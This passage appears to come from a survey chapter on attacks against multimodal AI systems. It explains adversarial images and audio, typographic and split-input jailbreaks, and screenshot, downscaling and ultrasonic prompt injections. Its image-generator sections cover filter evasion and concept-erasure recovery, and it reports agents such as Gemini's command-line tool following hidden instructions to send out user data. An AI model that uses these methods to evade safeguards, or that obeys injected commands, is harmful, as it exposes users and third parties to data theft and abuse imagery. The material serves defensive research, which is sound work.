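### Illusions in shared embedding spaces

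Some attacks need only the encoder. CLIP, which many open multimodal models use, consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Its developers trained the two together so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. An attacker can exploit this by choosing any text t and searching for the δ that maximises

cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The result is an adversarial illusion. An altered photograph of a cat can have a vector close to that of the text "an unpaid invoice", and the error carries over to every system that relies on the encoder. An image search may return the cat for a query about invoices, and a classifier may label it as an accounting document. The attacker doesn't need to know which system will use the picture. Where an embedding space also covers sound, the same method can match a picture to a recording.

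*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) measured how often attacks on image-text matching succeed against models other than the one they were developed on. The average success rate ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model was used to develop the attacks. Images developed on one version of CLIP succeeded about 84% of the time against another version, but only 32% to 50% of the time against ALBEF, a matching model with a different design.

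An illusion changes what a picture appears to show, but an image can also be optimised to act as an instruction. Bailey and colleagues tried informally to move an image's vectors close to those of a written command, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. Image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. They got around this by matching the model's outputs instead, optimising an image until the model answered as if it had been told to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. With no limit on the change to the image, 85% of the model's answers to test questions fitted the false location, but with changes limited to 8/255, only 5% did.

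### Sound

Models that accept speech often convert a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of its energy at each frequency over time, before an encoder turns it into vectors. Gradients can pass through all of these stages, so an attacker can use the same loss and update, adding δ to the sound wave. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second contains 160,000 values to adjust, slightly more than in a 224 by 224 colour image.

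Hiding a change to a recording from listeners requires a different limit on its size. A faint hiss is obvious in a silent passage but not under music, because loud sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Attackers can therefore make larger changes where the recording is loud. If they play the sound through a loudspeaker, echoes and background noise may destroy a finely tuned change. Averaging the loss over many simulated rooms makes the attack more likely to survive these conditions, but usually makes the change more audible. Sending the sound as an email attachment avoids the echoes and noise, though heavy compression by the service may also destroy the change.

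Bailey and colleagues discuss 2023 work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that used both images and sounds for indirect prompt injection. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on audio and speech as well as on images and video. There are so few measurements on current models that it is hard to tell whether sound or images are easier to exploit.

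### Carrying an attack to another model

All the 2023 attacks above required the target model's weights. An attacker without them can optimise an image against other models and hope that it works on the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried this with more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model but did little or nothing to the others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once jailbroke all eight about as quickly as optimising against one, but the image jailbroke no model outside the group.

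Jailbreak images transferred to some extent between models that were nearly identical. One test used four models that started from the same weights, three of which were trained on extra data. An image developed on the first model raised the rating for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with 87.5% on the first. Attacking eight very similar models together gave almost full success on a ninth. The exception was that no jailbreak transferred to a model whose developers had trained the connection between encoder and language model in a separate stage beforehand.

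Attacks that only spoil a model's description of an image transfer much more easily. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA images optimised against OpenFlamingo, another open model. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on these. The two systems use different language models but the same CLIP encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that this kind of transfer depends mainly on the encoder.

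Most of the later successes on closed models also concern descriptions. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports results for M-Attack, an earlier method for making a model describe a picture as something the attacker has chosen. It succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, 34% on GPT-5-mini, 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. The paper that introduced M-Attack, cited in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The studies may have used different source models or counted successes differently.

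*SGHA-Attack* (2026) made Claude 3.5 give the attacker's chosen description 26% of the time, compared with 7% for M-Attack. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which also tested GPT-5.4, plain transfer is less effective on commercial models because they differ more from the attacker's source models. Its attacks on commercial models therefore combined several source models and randomly varied the image during the search.

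These results don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues. To change a description, an attacker only has to alter what the picture appears to show, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions probably represent that in similar ways. To jailbreak a model, the attacker needs vectors that make a particular language model behave differently, which seems to depend on the details of its training. The evidence that invisible jailbreaks transfer to closed models is therefore weak. (Schaeffer and colleagues are careful not to claim that such attacks don't exist.)

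A false description can still do harm, for example if an agent approves a refund because it misreads a photograph of damaged goods. Many products also run on open models, and a company that lightly retrains one may end up with a model so nearly identical to the original that jailbreaks transfer between them.

Attackers can also estimate the gradient without the weights. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses a method called SPSA, which in its basic form adds a random pattern r of +1s and −1s to the image, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two losses:

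g ≈ r · [ L(x + c r) − L(x − c r) ] / 2c,

where c is a small constant. Two runs of the model thus give a rough gradient for every pixel. The estimate is very noisy, so the search needs many steps, and it needs a numerical loss, which a service that returns only text does not supply. The tests covered InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which are all open models from 2023.

### Encoders trained to resist

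If the weakness is mainly in the encoder, developers could replace the encoder and keep the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with a method called FARE. They retrained CLIP's image encoder to make the following loss small on each image x:

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and z is an altered image. FARE uses the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image in place of a correct label. Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace the original in an existing model without further training of that model. Retraining the encoder took about 0.2% of the computation originally used to train CLIP.

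Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA write six chosen texts, one of them an email tool call, using 25 images for each. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, the attack always worked with the original encoder and never with FARE's. With a limit of 64/255, jailbreaks succeeded on 36 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 23 with FARE's, compared with 12 or 13 without an attack. Using FARE's encoder lowered LLaVA's caption score on ordinary images from 115.5 to 102.4. They warn that the jailbreak test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

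Malik and colleagues showed that FARE is much weaker against stronger attacks. At 8/255, attacks aiming for a chosen caption again mostly succeeded. Their own models use encoders that earlier researchers had trained adversarially from the start on huge collections of captioned images. They trained the connection and the language model around such an encoder rather than fitting it into a finished LLaVA, so its vectors did not have to resemble CLIP's. Their best version also trained the language model on attacked images. The table gives that version's average caption score on two datasets and the number of toxic outputs from about 1,200 prompts paired with a jailbreak image.

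| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, strongest attack at 8/255 | Toxic outputs at 16/255 | Toxic outputs at 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 573 | 541 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 274 | 626 |
| Best version by Malik and colleagues | 92.1 | 43.5 | 196 | 261 |

This is a large improvement, but the best model still loses more than half of its caption score to changes that are hard to see. With changes of 128/255, half of the full brightness range, FARE did worse than the undefended encoder. Robust encoders therefore protect an honest user from a doctored photograph better than they protect a developer from a user who can submit any image. The evidence comes from small open models, so it doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

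The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images but kept the standard CLIP encoder, its caption score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. Pairing a robust encoder with a fragile one removed most of the robust encoder's benefit, because the attacker could target the fragile one.

Altering the image before the model processes it takes less computation than retraining. Qi and colleagues added noise and then used an image generator to remove it, which reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that were toxic from 66% under the unlimited attack to between 31% and 34%, about the level without an attack. Malik and colleagues found that random noise alone raised the standard model's scores under attack from near zero to about those of robust models. The improvement held even when the attacker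 averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but not when the attacker fully adapted to the defence.

None of these encoders can be expected to stop an instruction that a person could read in the picture. FARE's loss keeps the vectors of unaltered images as they were, and a photograph of a note saying "forward the files" is an unaltered image, so the new encoder should pass the note's meaning to the language model just as the old one did. Developers also want encoders to read text well, and an encoder that does so can read the note too. With one of the robust encoders that Malik and colleagues tested, LLaVA correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in pictures, almost the same as the 42.9% with standard CLIP.

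## Instructions written in pictures, spoken aloud or split across inputs

An attacker who writes an instruction legibly in a picture doesn't need to optimise pixels or have access to the model's weights, because the attack works when the model reads the text correctly. The same is true of a command spoken in a recording, or a request split between a picture and the typed message.

Most safety training has used text, so a model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request in a picture. This is another case of mismatched generalisation. A filter that checks only typed messages misses instructions in images or audio. A filter that checks each part of a request separately misses harmful requests whose parts are harmless alone.

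### Typographic prompts

The best-known attack of this kind is *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023). It rewords a forbidden question as the heading of a list and prints it as an image, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 underneath. A harmless typed message then asks the model to fill in the empty items.

FigStep's 2023 tests covered 500 questions on six open models, with five attempts at each question. The method obtained prohibited answers to 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% when the questions were simply typed. A smaller test separated the effect of the picture from that of the wording. Typing all of FigStep's words succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA and 30% on MiniGPT-4, while moving the list into a picture raised these figures to 92% and 90%. The list format also mattered, since a picture of the plain question, with a request to answer it, never worked on LLaVA and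 worked 26% of the time on MiniGPT-4. Asking a model to complete a list seems to have much the same effect as forcing the opening of its reply.

FigStep now fails on some models but still works on others. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, made one attempt at each of 313 requests and reported success rates of 0% on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. A company's smaller models may be much more vulnerable than its larger ones. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found that a single attempt worked 33% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5.

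Results for the same model also vary widely. Gong and colleagues reported 48% for FigStep on GPT-4o, *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) reported 20%, and Chen and colleagues reported 0%. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. The two higher figures come from sets that include requests for legal, financial and health advice, and GPT-4o answered 28% of Gong and colleagues' questions without any attack. The number of attempts, the judges and perhaps the version of GPT-4o also differed.

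A model that refuses requests printed plainly in a picture may still comply when they are disguised. Chen and colleagues also tested pictures with the request written in mirror writing or Base64, along with a typed hint on how to decode it. These worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o but at most 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Requests split between picture and text

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a hospital staff pass and types "Help me make one like this with my photo on it". A captioning model describes the picture as "a hospital staff pass on a table", and a filter allows the caption. A second filter allows the typed message, which would be harmless with a picture of a birthday card. The request for help with forging a pass is clear only when the picture and message are considered together, and each filter checks only one of them.

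Stricter filters would not solve this. A user could instead send a picture of a note showing a colleague's password, with the message "Read out everything written on it".

| Picture | "Help me make one like this with my photo on it" | "Read out everything written on it" |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff pass | Harmful | Harmless |
| Note with a colleague's password | Harmless | Harmful |

A caption filter that blocks the staff pass also blocks the harmless request to read it out, and a text filter that blocks the request to make a copy also blocks a request to make a decorated note.

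Adding the two filters' scores doesn't help either. Suppose the pictures score a and b, the messages score c and d, and the system blocks any pair whose total exceeds τ. Blocking both harmful pairs requires a + c > τ and b + d > τ, so a + b + c + d must be more than 2τ. Allowing both harmless pairs requires a + d ≤ τ and b + c ≤ τ, so the same sum must be at most 2τ. No set of scores can meet both requirements, so the system has to judge the picture and the message together.

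*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such pairs. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later benchmark, HoliSafe, which groups pairs by whether the picture, the text, both or neither is unsafe alone. The distinction matters because earlier safety tests often used cases in which one part was already unsafe, according to *CSR-Bench* (2026). A model could pass those tests without combining the two parts, so a high score is weak evidence that it would refuse to copy the staff pass.

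A cruder method is to cut up the instruction. Gong and colleagues divided a picture of a harmful phrase into pieces that each showed a meaningless fragment, and asked the model to join them. This raised FigStep's success rate from 34% to 70% on GPT-4V and from 48% to 62% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had said it used a tool to check text in pictures, and the fragments probably got past it. These are early results, but Chen and colleagues found that a related attack still worked, which breaks a request into sub-questions and shows them in a collage among unrelated pictures. On GPT-4o, the harmful request alone succeeded 1.3% of the time, the request with an unrelated picture 0%, and the collage 28%. The collage also succeeded 32% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted both FigStep and mirror writing.

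A picture can help an attack succeed even if it contains none of the harmful request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, paired harmful requests with different pictures and tested 16 models. On average, attacks succeeded 35% of the time with no picture, 37% with a blank one and 48% with a picture of an authorisation document. A fake authorisation document gives the model a reason to comply but contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect. The wording of the request had a larger effect, with success rates differing by over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective styles.

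### Speech, video and longer conversations

Some voice assistants transcribe speech before the language model processes it, so the usual text safeguards apply. Others give the model the audio directly, so a text filter can help only if the developer adds a transcript. Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone. "How many of these can I take?" is a routine question in a calm voice but could be a sign of crisis in a distressed one. An attacker might also use an urgent or official tone to make a request seem authorised. The audio version of Best-of-N jailbreaking randomly varies features such as speed, pitch and volume. Few studies have measured how much tone alone affects current models.

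Video gives an attacker more places to put the parts of a request. Software usually samples a video, perhaps at one frame per second, and passes the frames to the model as a series of images. Suppose a one-minute video yields 60 frames, three of them carry parts of a request, and a filter saves time by checking 10 frames chosen at random. It misses all three parts with probability

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58),

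or about 57%, and it sees all three only 0.35% of the time. Checking every frame solves the problem only if the filter also considers the frames together. Only four of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate specifically target video, so there is little evidence on how often such attacks succeed.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Das and colleagues used a picture of a forbidden activity with a harmful phrase printed underneath. They first asked the model to describe the picture, then to imagine the scene as fiction, such as a film script, and finally to give instructions for the task in the caption. By the third message, the attack had succeeded 77% of the time on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 92% on a small LLaVA model. These rates may be somewhat high, because an answer counted as harmful if either of two judge models rated it at least 4 out of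 5. The harmful phrase appeared only in the picture, so a filter that checked only the typed messages would have missed it.

### Text on an agent's screen

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop often work from screenshots, so an advertisement, a product review or a photograph of a sign can appear in the same image as the user's own windows. A filter that scans a web page's code for hidden text can't find words inside a photograph. If the model follows instructions in the photograph, that is an indirect prompt injection, with the same root cause as one in an email.

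A model can read text that a person can barely see. Gong and colleagues printed FigStep's text on a background of almost the same dark colour, and the attack's success rate on three open models fell by only 4 to 12 percentage points. In October 2025 the browser company Brave hid instructions in faint text on a web page, and Perplexity's Comet browser followed them when it processed a screenshot of the page.

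Attacks written in very small text succeed less often. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as images 1,024 pixels square. With letters 6 pixels high, success ranged from 0.3% on GPT-4o to 24% on a small Qwen model, but at 10 pixels it was close to its peak on all four models tested. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 but made no difference on GPT-4o. Heavy blurring cut success on Claude from 18% to 0.7%, though an agent could hardly do its job with blurred screenshots. The study tested jailbreaks rather than injections, but a model must be able to read an injection too.

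Resizing can reveal text that was not visible in the original. Suppose software shrinks a picture from 3,584 pixels square to 896 pixels square, the size that Gemma 3's encoder takes. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can write an instruction using only those pixels. In the full-size picture, a black dot in a white block lowers the block's average brightness by only one sixteenth, so a person sees faint speckling at most. After resizing, only the kept pixels remain, so the text is legible.

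In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used this method against several Google products. In one demonstration, an ordinary-looking picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The program had been set up to run tools without asking the user. Resizing the picture by averaging each block of pixels, instead of picking one pixel from it, would leave the text as faint as before. Some common resizing methods average the pixels but give some more weight than others, and attackers can exploit those weights. Developers can also refuse oversized pictures or show the user the resized version, which helps only if the user looks at it.

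### Audio played over the user's voice

A microphone records everyone in the room. If a user says u(t) while an attacker plays a(t), the assistant receives roughly

y(t) = u(t) + λ a(t),

where λ is the relative loudness of the attacker's sound. No markers separate the speakers, and the attacker needs no access to the user's accounts or files. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested ten ways of making such commands hard for people to notice or understand, including whispering, foreign languages and ultrasound. They began the commands with phrases that imitated a change of task, so that the model would treat them as newer instructions.

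The ultrasonic version relies on a flaw in microphones. The attacker plays [1 + m a(t)] cos(2πft), where m is a constant and f is above 20 kHz, too high for people to hear. A microphone's response is not perfectly linear, so its output includes a small term proportional to the square of its input. Squaring the signal produces

½[1 + m a(t)]² = ½ + m a(t) + ½ m² a(t)²,

plus a part at twice the original frequency, which the microphone's circuits filter out. The term m a(t) is the spoken command, now at ordinary frequencies.

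Across all ten methods, the 11 models followed the attacker's command 49% of the time on average. The ultrasonic method averaged 82% and whispering 6%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least vulnerable at 27%. However, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary spoken requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low rate may be due more to poor comprehension than to good security.

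These tests recorded tool calls in a sandbox, but Liu and colleagues also tried the attacks on a commercial phone with 20 volunteers. Commands in the inaudible group succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers seldom noticed them. In a separate physical test, the average success rate across the methods was 69% with the loudspeaker facing the device and 28% with it at a right angle.

Liu and colleagues' defence separates the recording into two tracks, compares the voices, and transcribes the quieter track. If the voices differ and the quieter one says something meaningful, the defence blocks the command. This reduced the success rate of the ultrasonic method from 82% to 34% and of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in a street, bus, station or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. They suggest asking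 the user for confirmation in such places. The defence is also less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's own voice.

### Turning pictures into text first

One remedy is to convert each picture into text and apply existing text safeguards. Gong and colleagues tried a simple version of this against FigStep. Their software detected the text in 89% of the pictures, but Llama 2 classified only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. Most of the failures therefore came from classifying the text rather than reading it, so a better classifier would help.

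Conversion could also catch the request to copy the staff pass if one filter receives both the caption and the typed message. It would fail if the caption were only "a plastic card on a table". A captioning model that is given the user's question is more likely to include the relevant detail. Like paraphrasing, conversion does little against prompt injection, because an accurate caption repeats the injected instruction.

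A system that is more cautious about pictures can also become much less useful. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) studied harmful requests disguised in forms such as mathematical notation. Attaching an unrelated picture made these attacks less successful on five models, contrary to the usual expectation that pictures weaken safety. But it also raised the share of harmless requests that models refused, to between 20% and 79%. When the picture was combined with a defence called SAGE, Gemini models refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests. Applying the defence only when a detector flagged a request eliminated this increase in refusals, but protection then depended on how many attacks the detector caught.

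Checking the model's answer avoids the problem of converting the request to text, since a harmful answer is usually text whatever form the request took. Azulay and colleagues found that a small guard model flagged most of the harmful answers their picture-based cipher produced.

### Does safety training on text carry over?

On many newer models, a request succeeds less often when printed as a picture than when typed, which suggests that text-only safety training carries over at least partly. Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 51% for typed requests and 41% for the same requests in pictures, and misread pictures explain only a small part of the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that success rates fell from 36% to 8% on GPT-4o and from 47% to 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed on the Qwen model.

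Balakrishnan and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours text, because 23% of their prompts came from GCG, which optimises strings as tokens. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76% of the time as text and 5% as pictures. But ordinary jailbreak prompts, the largest group, also succeeded less often as pictures, with their success rate on Claude falling from 43% to 21%. Some models thus seem to refuse requests printed in pictures too, although outsiders can't tell whether the refusals carried over from text or whether developers also trained on pictures.

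Azulay and colleagues tested less direct attacks and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their visual cipher, one picture assigns words to symbols and another spells out the request in those symbols. The text version uses nonsense words in place of the symbols. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded within five attempts.

| Model | Text cipher | Visual cipher | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
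| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 49.1% |

They argue that safety training on text doesn't automatically generalise to pictures. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this strongly, but on the other models in the table the two ciphers differ by less than 10 percentage points. In another of their attacks, which hides the forbidden concept in riddles, text worked better than pictures on all five models where they tried both. Whether training carries over therefore seems to depend on the model and the disguise. (Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models have since replaced the ones in the table.)

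Telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for training. When Gong and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to check pictures for harmful instructions, FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

Training on mixed inputs is more promising, but the examples need to cover harmless combinations as well as harmful ones. A model trained on only the two harmful pairs in the staff pass example could learn to refuse any question about a pass or a note. Developers also need to repeat the tests as models improve. Azulay and colleagues found that many of their visual attacks failed because the model misinterpreted the picture, so a model that interprets pictures better could be easier to attack.

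## Image and video generators

Many multimodal models can produce images as well as accept them as input. An attacker may want an image the developer forbids, such as a sexual or violent one, or an image of a real person in a scene that never happened. A false image of a real person can harm someone who has never used the system.

A typical text-to-image system has four parts. A prompt filter checks the user's words, then a text encoder, often CLIP's, turns them into vectors. The generator makes a picture from the vectors, and an output filter checks the picture before the user sees it. Developers can also retrain the generator so that it no longer draws a particular concept.

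Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over perhaps 50 steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current image z twice, once with the prompt's vectors c and once with an empty prompt ∅. The software combines the two estimates as

ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

and removes part of the estimated noise. The difference in brackets is the effect of the prompt. The constant s, often about 7.5, exaggerates it so that the picture fits the prompt more closely.

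### Rewording the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested one on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022, against five ways of rewriting a forbidden prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that produced an unsafe picture.

| Attack | How it rewrites the prompt | All 14 categories | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% | 2% |
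| MMA | Uses gradients to find other text with similar vectors | 64% | 60% |
| MJA | Uses metaphors | 41% | 8% |
| PGJ | Names harmless things that look alike | 22% | 10% |
| SneakyPrompt | Replaces blocked words by trial and error | 17% | 20% |
| DACA | Has a language model split the scene into harmless details | 10% | 4% |

MMA did best because it attacks the text encoder directly. It searches for a prompt p′ that contains no banned words and maximises cos(ψ(p′), ψ(p)), where p is the forbidden prompt and ψ is the encoder. The generator receives only the encoder's output vectors, so it produces much the same picture. The search needs white-box access to the encoder, while the other methods need only a way to submit prompts.

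A rewritten prompt succeeds only if it gets past the filter and still produces the forbidden image, so some of the low success rates may reflect a weak generator that could not process the new wording correctly.

A prompt classifier assesses the meaning of the whole prompt, so a synonym is less likely to get past it. It is more likely to miss a prompt that describes something harmless that would look like forbidden content in an image. According to *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026), people without technical expertise can get past moderation by simply rewording their prompts.

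### Comparing the picture with forbidden concepts

An output filter doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. The one released with Stable Diffusion turns the finished picture I into a CLIP vector φ(I) and compares it with stored vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each forbidden concept. It blocks the picture if, for any i,

cos(φ(I), vᵢ) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered this filter in 2022 and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence. Anyone running the model on their own computer could also switch it off.

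Even a longer list of concepts would leave a weakness, because one vector has to represent the whole picture. As a simplified example, suppose that a picture's vector is a·u + b·h, where u stands for the forbidden content, h for everything else, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The similarity to u is then

a / √(a² + b²).

The score is 1 if the picture contains only forbidden content, 0.71 if the forbidden and harmless parts have equal weight, and 0.45 if the harmless part has twice the weight. An attacker can therefore lower the score by adding harmless content without changing the forbidden part.

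### Removing a concept from the weights

If the generator couldn't draw a concept at all, switching off the filters would gain an attacker nothing. This is the aim of concept erasure. One well-known method from 2023, Erased Stable Diffusion, trains the generator's estimate for the concept's name c to match

ε₀(z, ∅) − η [ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z, ∅)],

where ε₀ is the original generator and η a positive constant. The bracket is the same difference as before with its sign reversed, so a prompt that names the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

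This changes the generator's response to c, but other vectors may still lead to the concept. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites several studies showing that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed. An attack called Concept Inversion searches for a vector that still works. The attacker takes pictures of the concept, adds known noise ε, and looks for the vector v that minimises

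E ‖ε − ε_θ(z, v)‖²,

where ε_θ is the erased generator, whose weights stay fixed. The result is the vector that best helps the generator reconstruct those pictures, and the attacker puts it in the prompt in place of the concept's name.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Concept Inversion used 25 pictures and 5,000 training steps, and took about 1.1 hours per erased model on one A100 data-centre chip. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for an adversarial prompt, took about 1.2 hours. Either attack costs a few dollars at ordinary rental prices, but both need the model's weights, and a hosted service normally gives customers no way to insert the vector that Concept Inversion learns. Erasure may therefore be more useful in a hosted model than in one anyone can download, which is where developers need it most.

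Erased concepts can also be recovered by means other than prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes attacks that find starting noise from which the erased model reconstructs the concept, and a study in which further training on unrelated data made erased concepts reappear. Other tests give the model an incomplete or partly denoised picture and have it complete the image. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that such tests have found traces of the removed concepts in many erased models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found the same problem in Flux, an open generator with a newer design.

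Developers have responded with a version of adversarial training. Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the software repeatedly searches for a vector that recovers the erased concept, then erases that too. However, erasure can damage other concepts, especially if developers choose at random what the generator should draw instead.

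### When a language model handles the request

In many current products, a multimodal language model reads the whole conversation, including any pictures, and writes the generator's prompt or produces the picture itself. It can recognise a reworded request that a word list would miss, but it can also assemble a forbidden scene from parts that a filter wouldn't block.

In *Beyond Visual Safety*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) exploited this ability. They started with 110 requests that GPT-5 always refused when asked directly. For each one, they had another generator draw the forbidden picture, cut it into four pieces, and shuffled the pieces into a grid with five harmless pictures. They then asked the target model to work out the original picture and draw a new one with the same meaning.

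This worked for 98% of the requests on GPT-5 and 95% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Replacing sensitive words worked for only 2% and 37%, and asking for a harmless picture and then changing it step by step worked for 4% and 55%. Yu and colleagues normally picked harmless pictures that contrasted strongly with the forbidden picture and with the pieces around them. When they picked at random, success on GPT-5 fell to 82%.

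They also asked for the new picture to have a second, harmless half. They believe this got the picture past the output filters, as the calculation with u and h would predict for a filter that represents each picture as a single vector.

The attack is less dangerous in practice than it looks from the 98% figure, because the attacker needs a forbidden picture to start with and so must already have a less restricted generator. The attack mainly gives the attacker more variety and perhaps better quality. One grid produced five different harmful pictures in five attempts. It is unclear which part of each product failed, since a chatbot may pass image requests to a separate generator.

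Yu and colleagues point out that studies overestimate how well jailbreaks work if they include requests for images of general violence, discrimination or offensive gestures, because GPT-5 drew these without a jailbreak.

### Harmful text inside a picture

Older generators could barely spell, but current ones can draw a readable poster or manual. In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 400 harmful requests, asking once for text and once for a picture containing the text. The model's compliance rate was on average 43.8 percentage points higher for pictures.

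One attack uses a language model to disguise the request and choose a layout, then revise both according to a judge's score. It succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests across GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, after about three rounds on average. On GPT-Image-2 it cost less than four cents per request. SneakyPrompt, which was designed for forbidden scenes, succeeded on 13% to 34%. AutoDAN-Turbo, a jailbreak method for text chatbots, averaged 81%, so the weakness doesn't depend on one unusually clever attack.

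Xie and colleagues also tried several filters on their GPT-Image-2 attacks. A word list missed 95%, as did a filter based on CLIP vectors. Q16, a classifier trained to recognise inappropriate images, missed 78% and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless samples. A guard model given the text extracted from the picture missed only 9% of the attacks in a standard layout, but 81% in the most effective disguised layout. Mirror writing was among the best disguises, because people can read it but the text-recognition software mostly could not.

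### Video

Video generators use similar chains, but the output filter has more to check. If it checks only a sample of frames, it can miss a short scene, as can happen with uploaded video. Even checking every frame may not be enough, because a movement can be objectionable when no single frame is. Many systems can also animate a photograph, which lets a user supply a real person's likeness without naming anyone. Researchers have published far fewer attacks on commercial video generators than on image generators, so it is hard to say how often these weaknesses matter in practice.

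### The Grok image-editing affair

One of the largest documented cases of misuse began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Plain requests worked without a jailbreak, and Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the full set were sexualised images of women.

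The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children. In its random sample of 20,000 images, 101 were sexualised images of children, from which it extrapolated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its figures are not counts of illegal images.

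A list of banned names would not have helped, because the likenesses came from the photographs, and no developer can erase every private person from a model. A filter also can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit. But the developer could have blocked all requests to undress real people.

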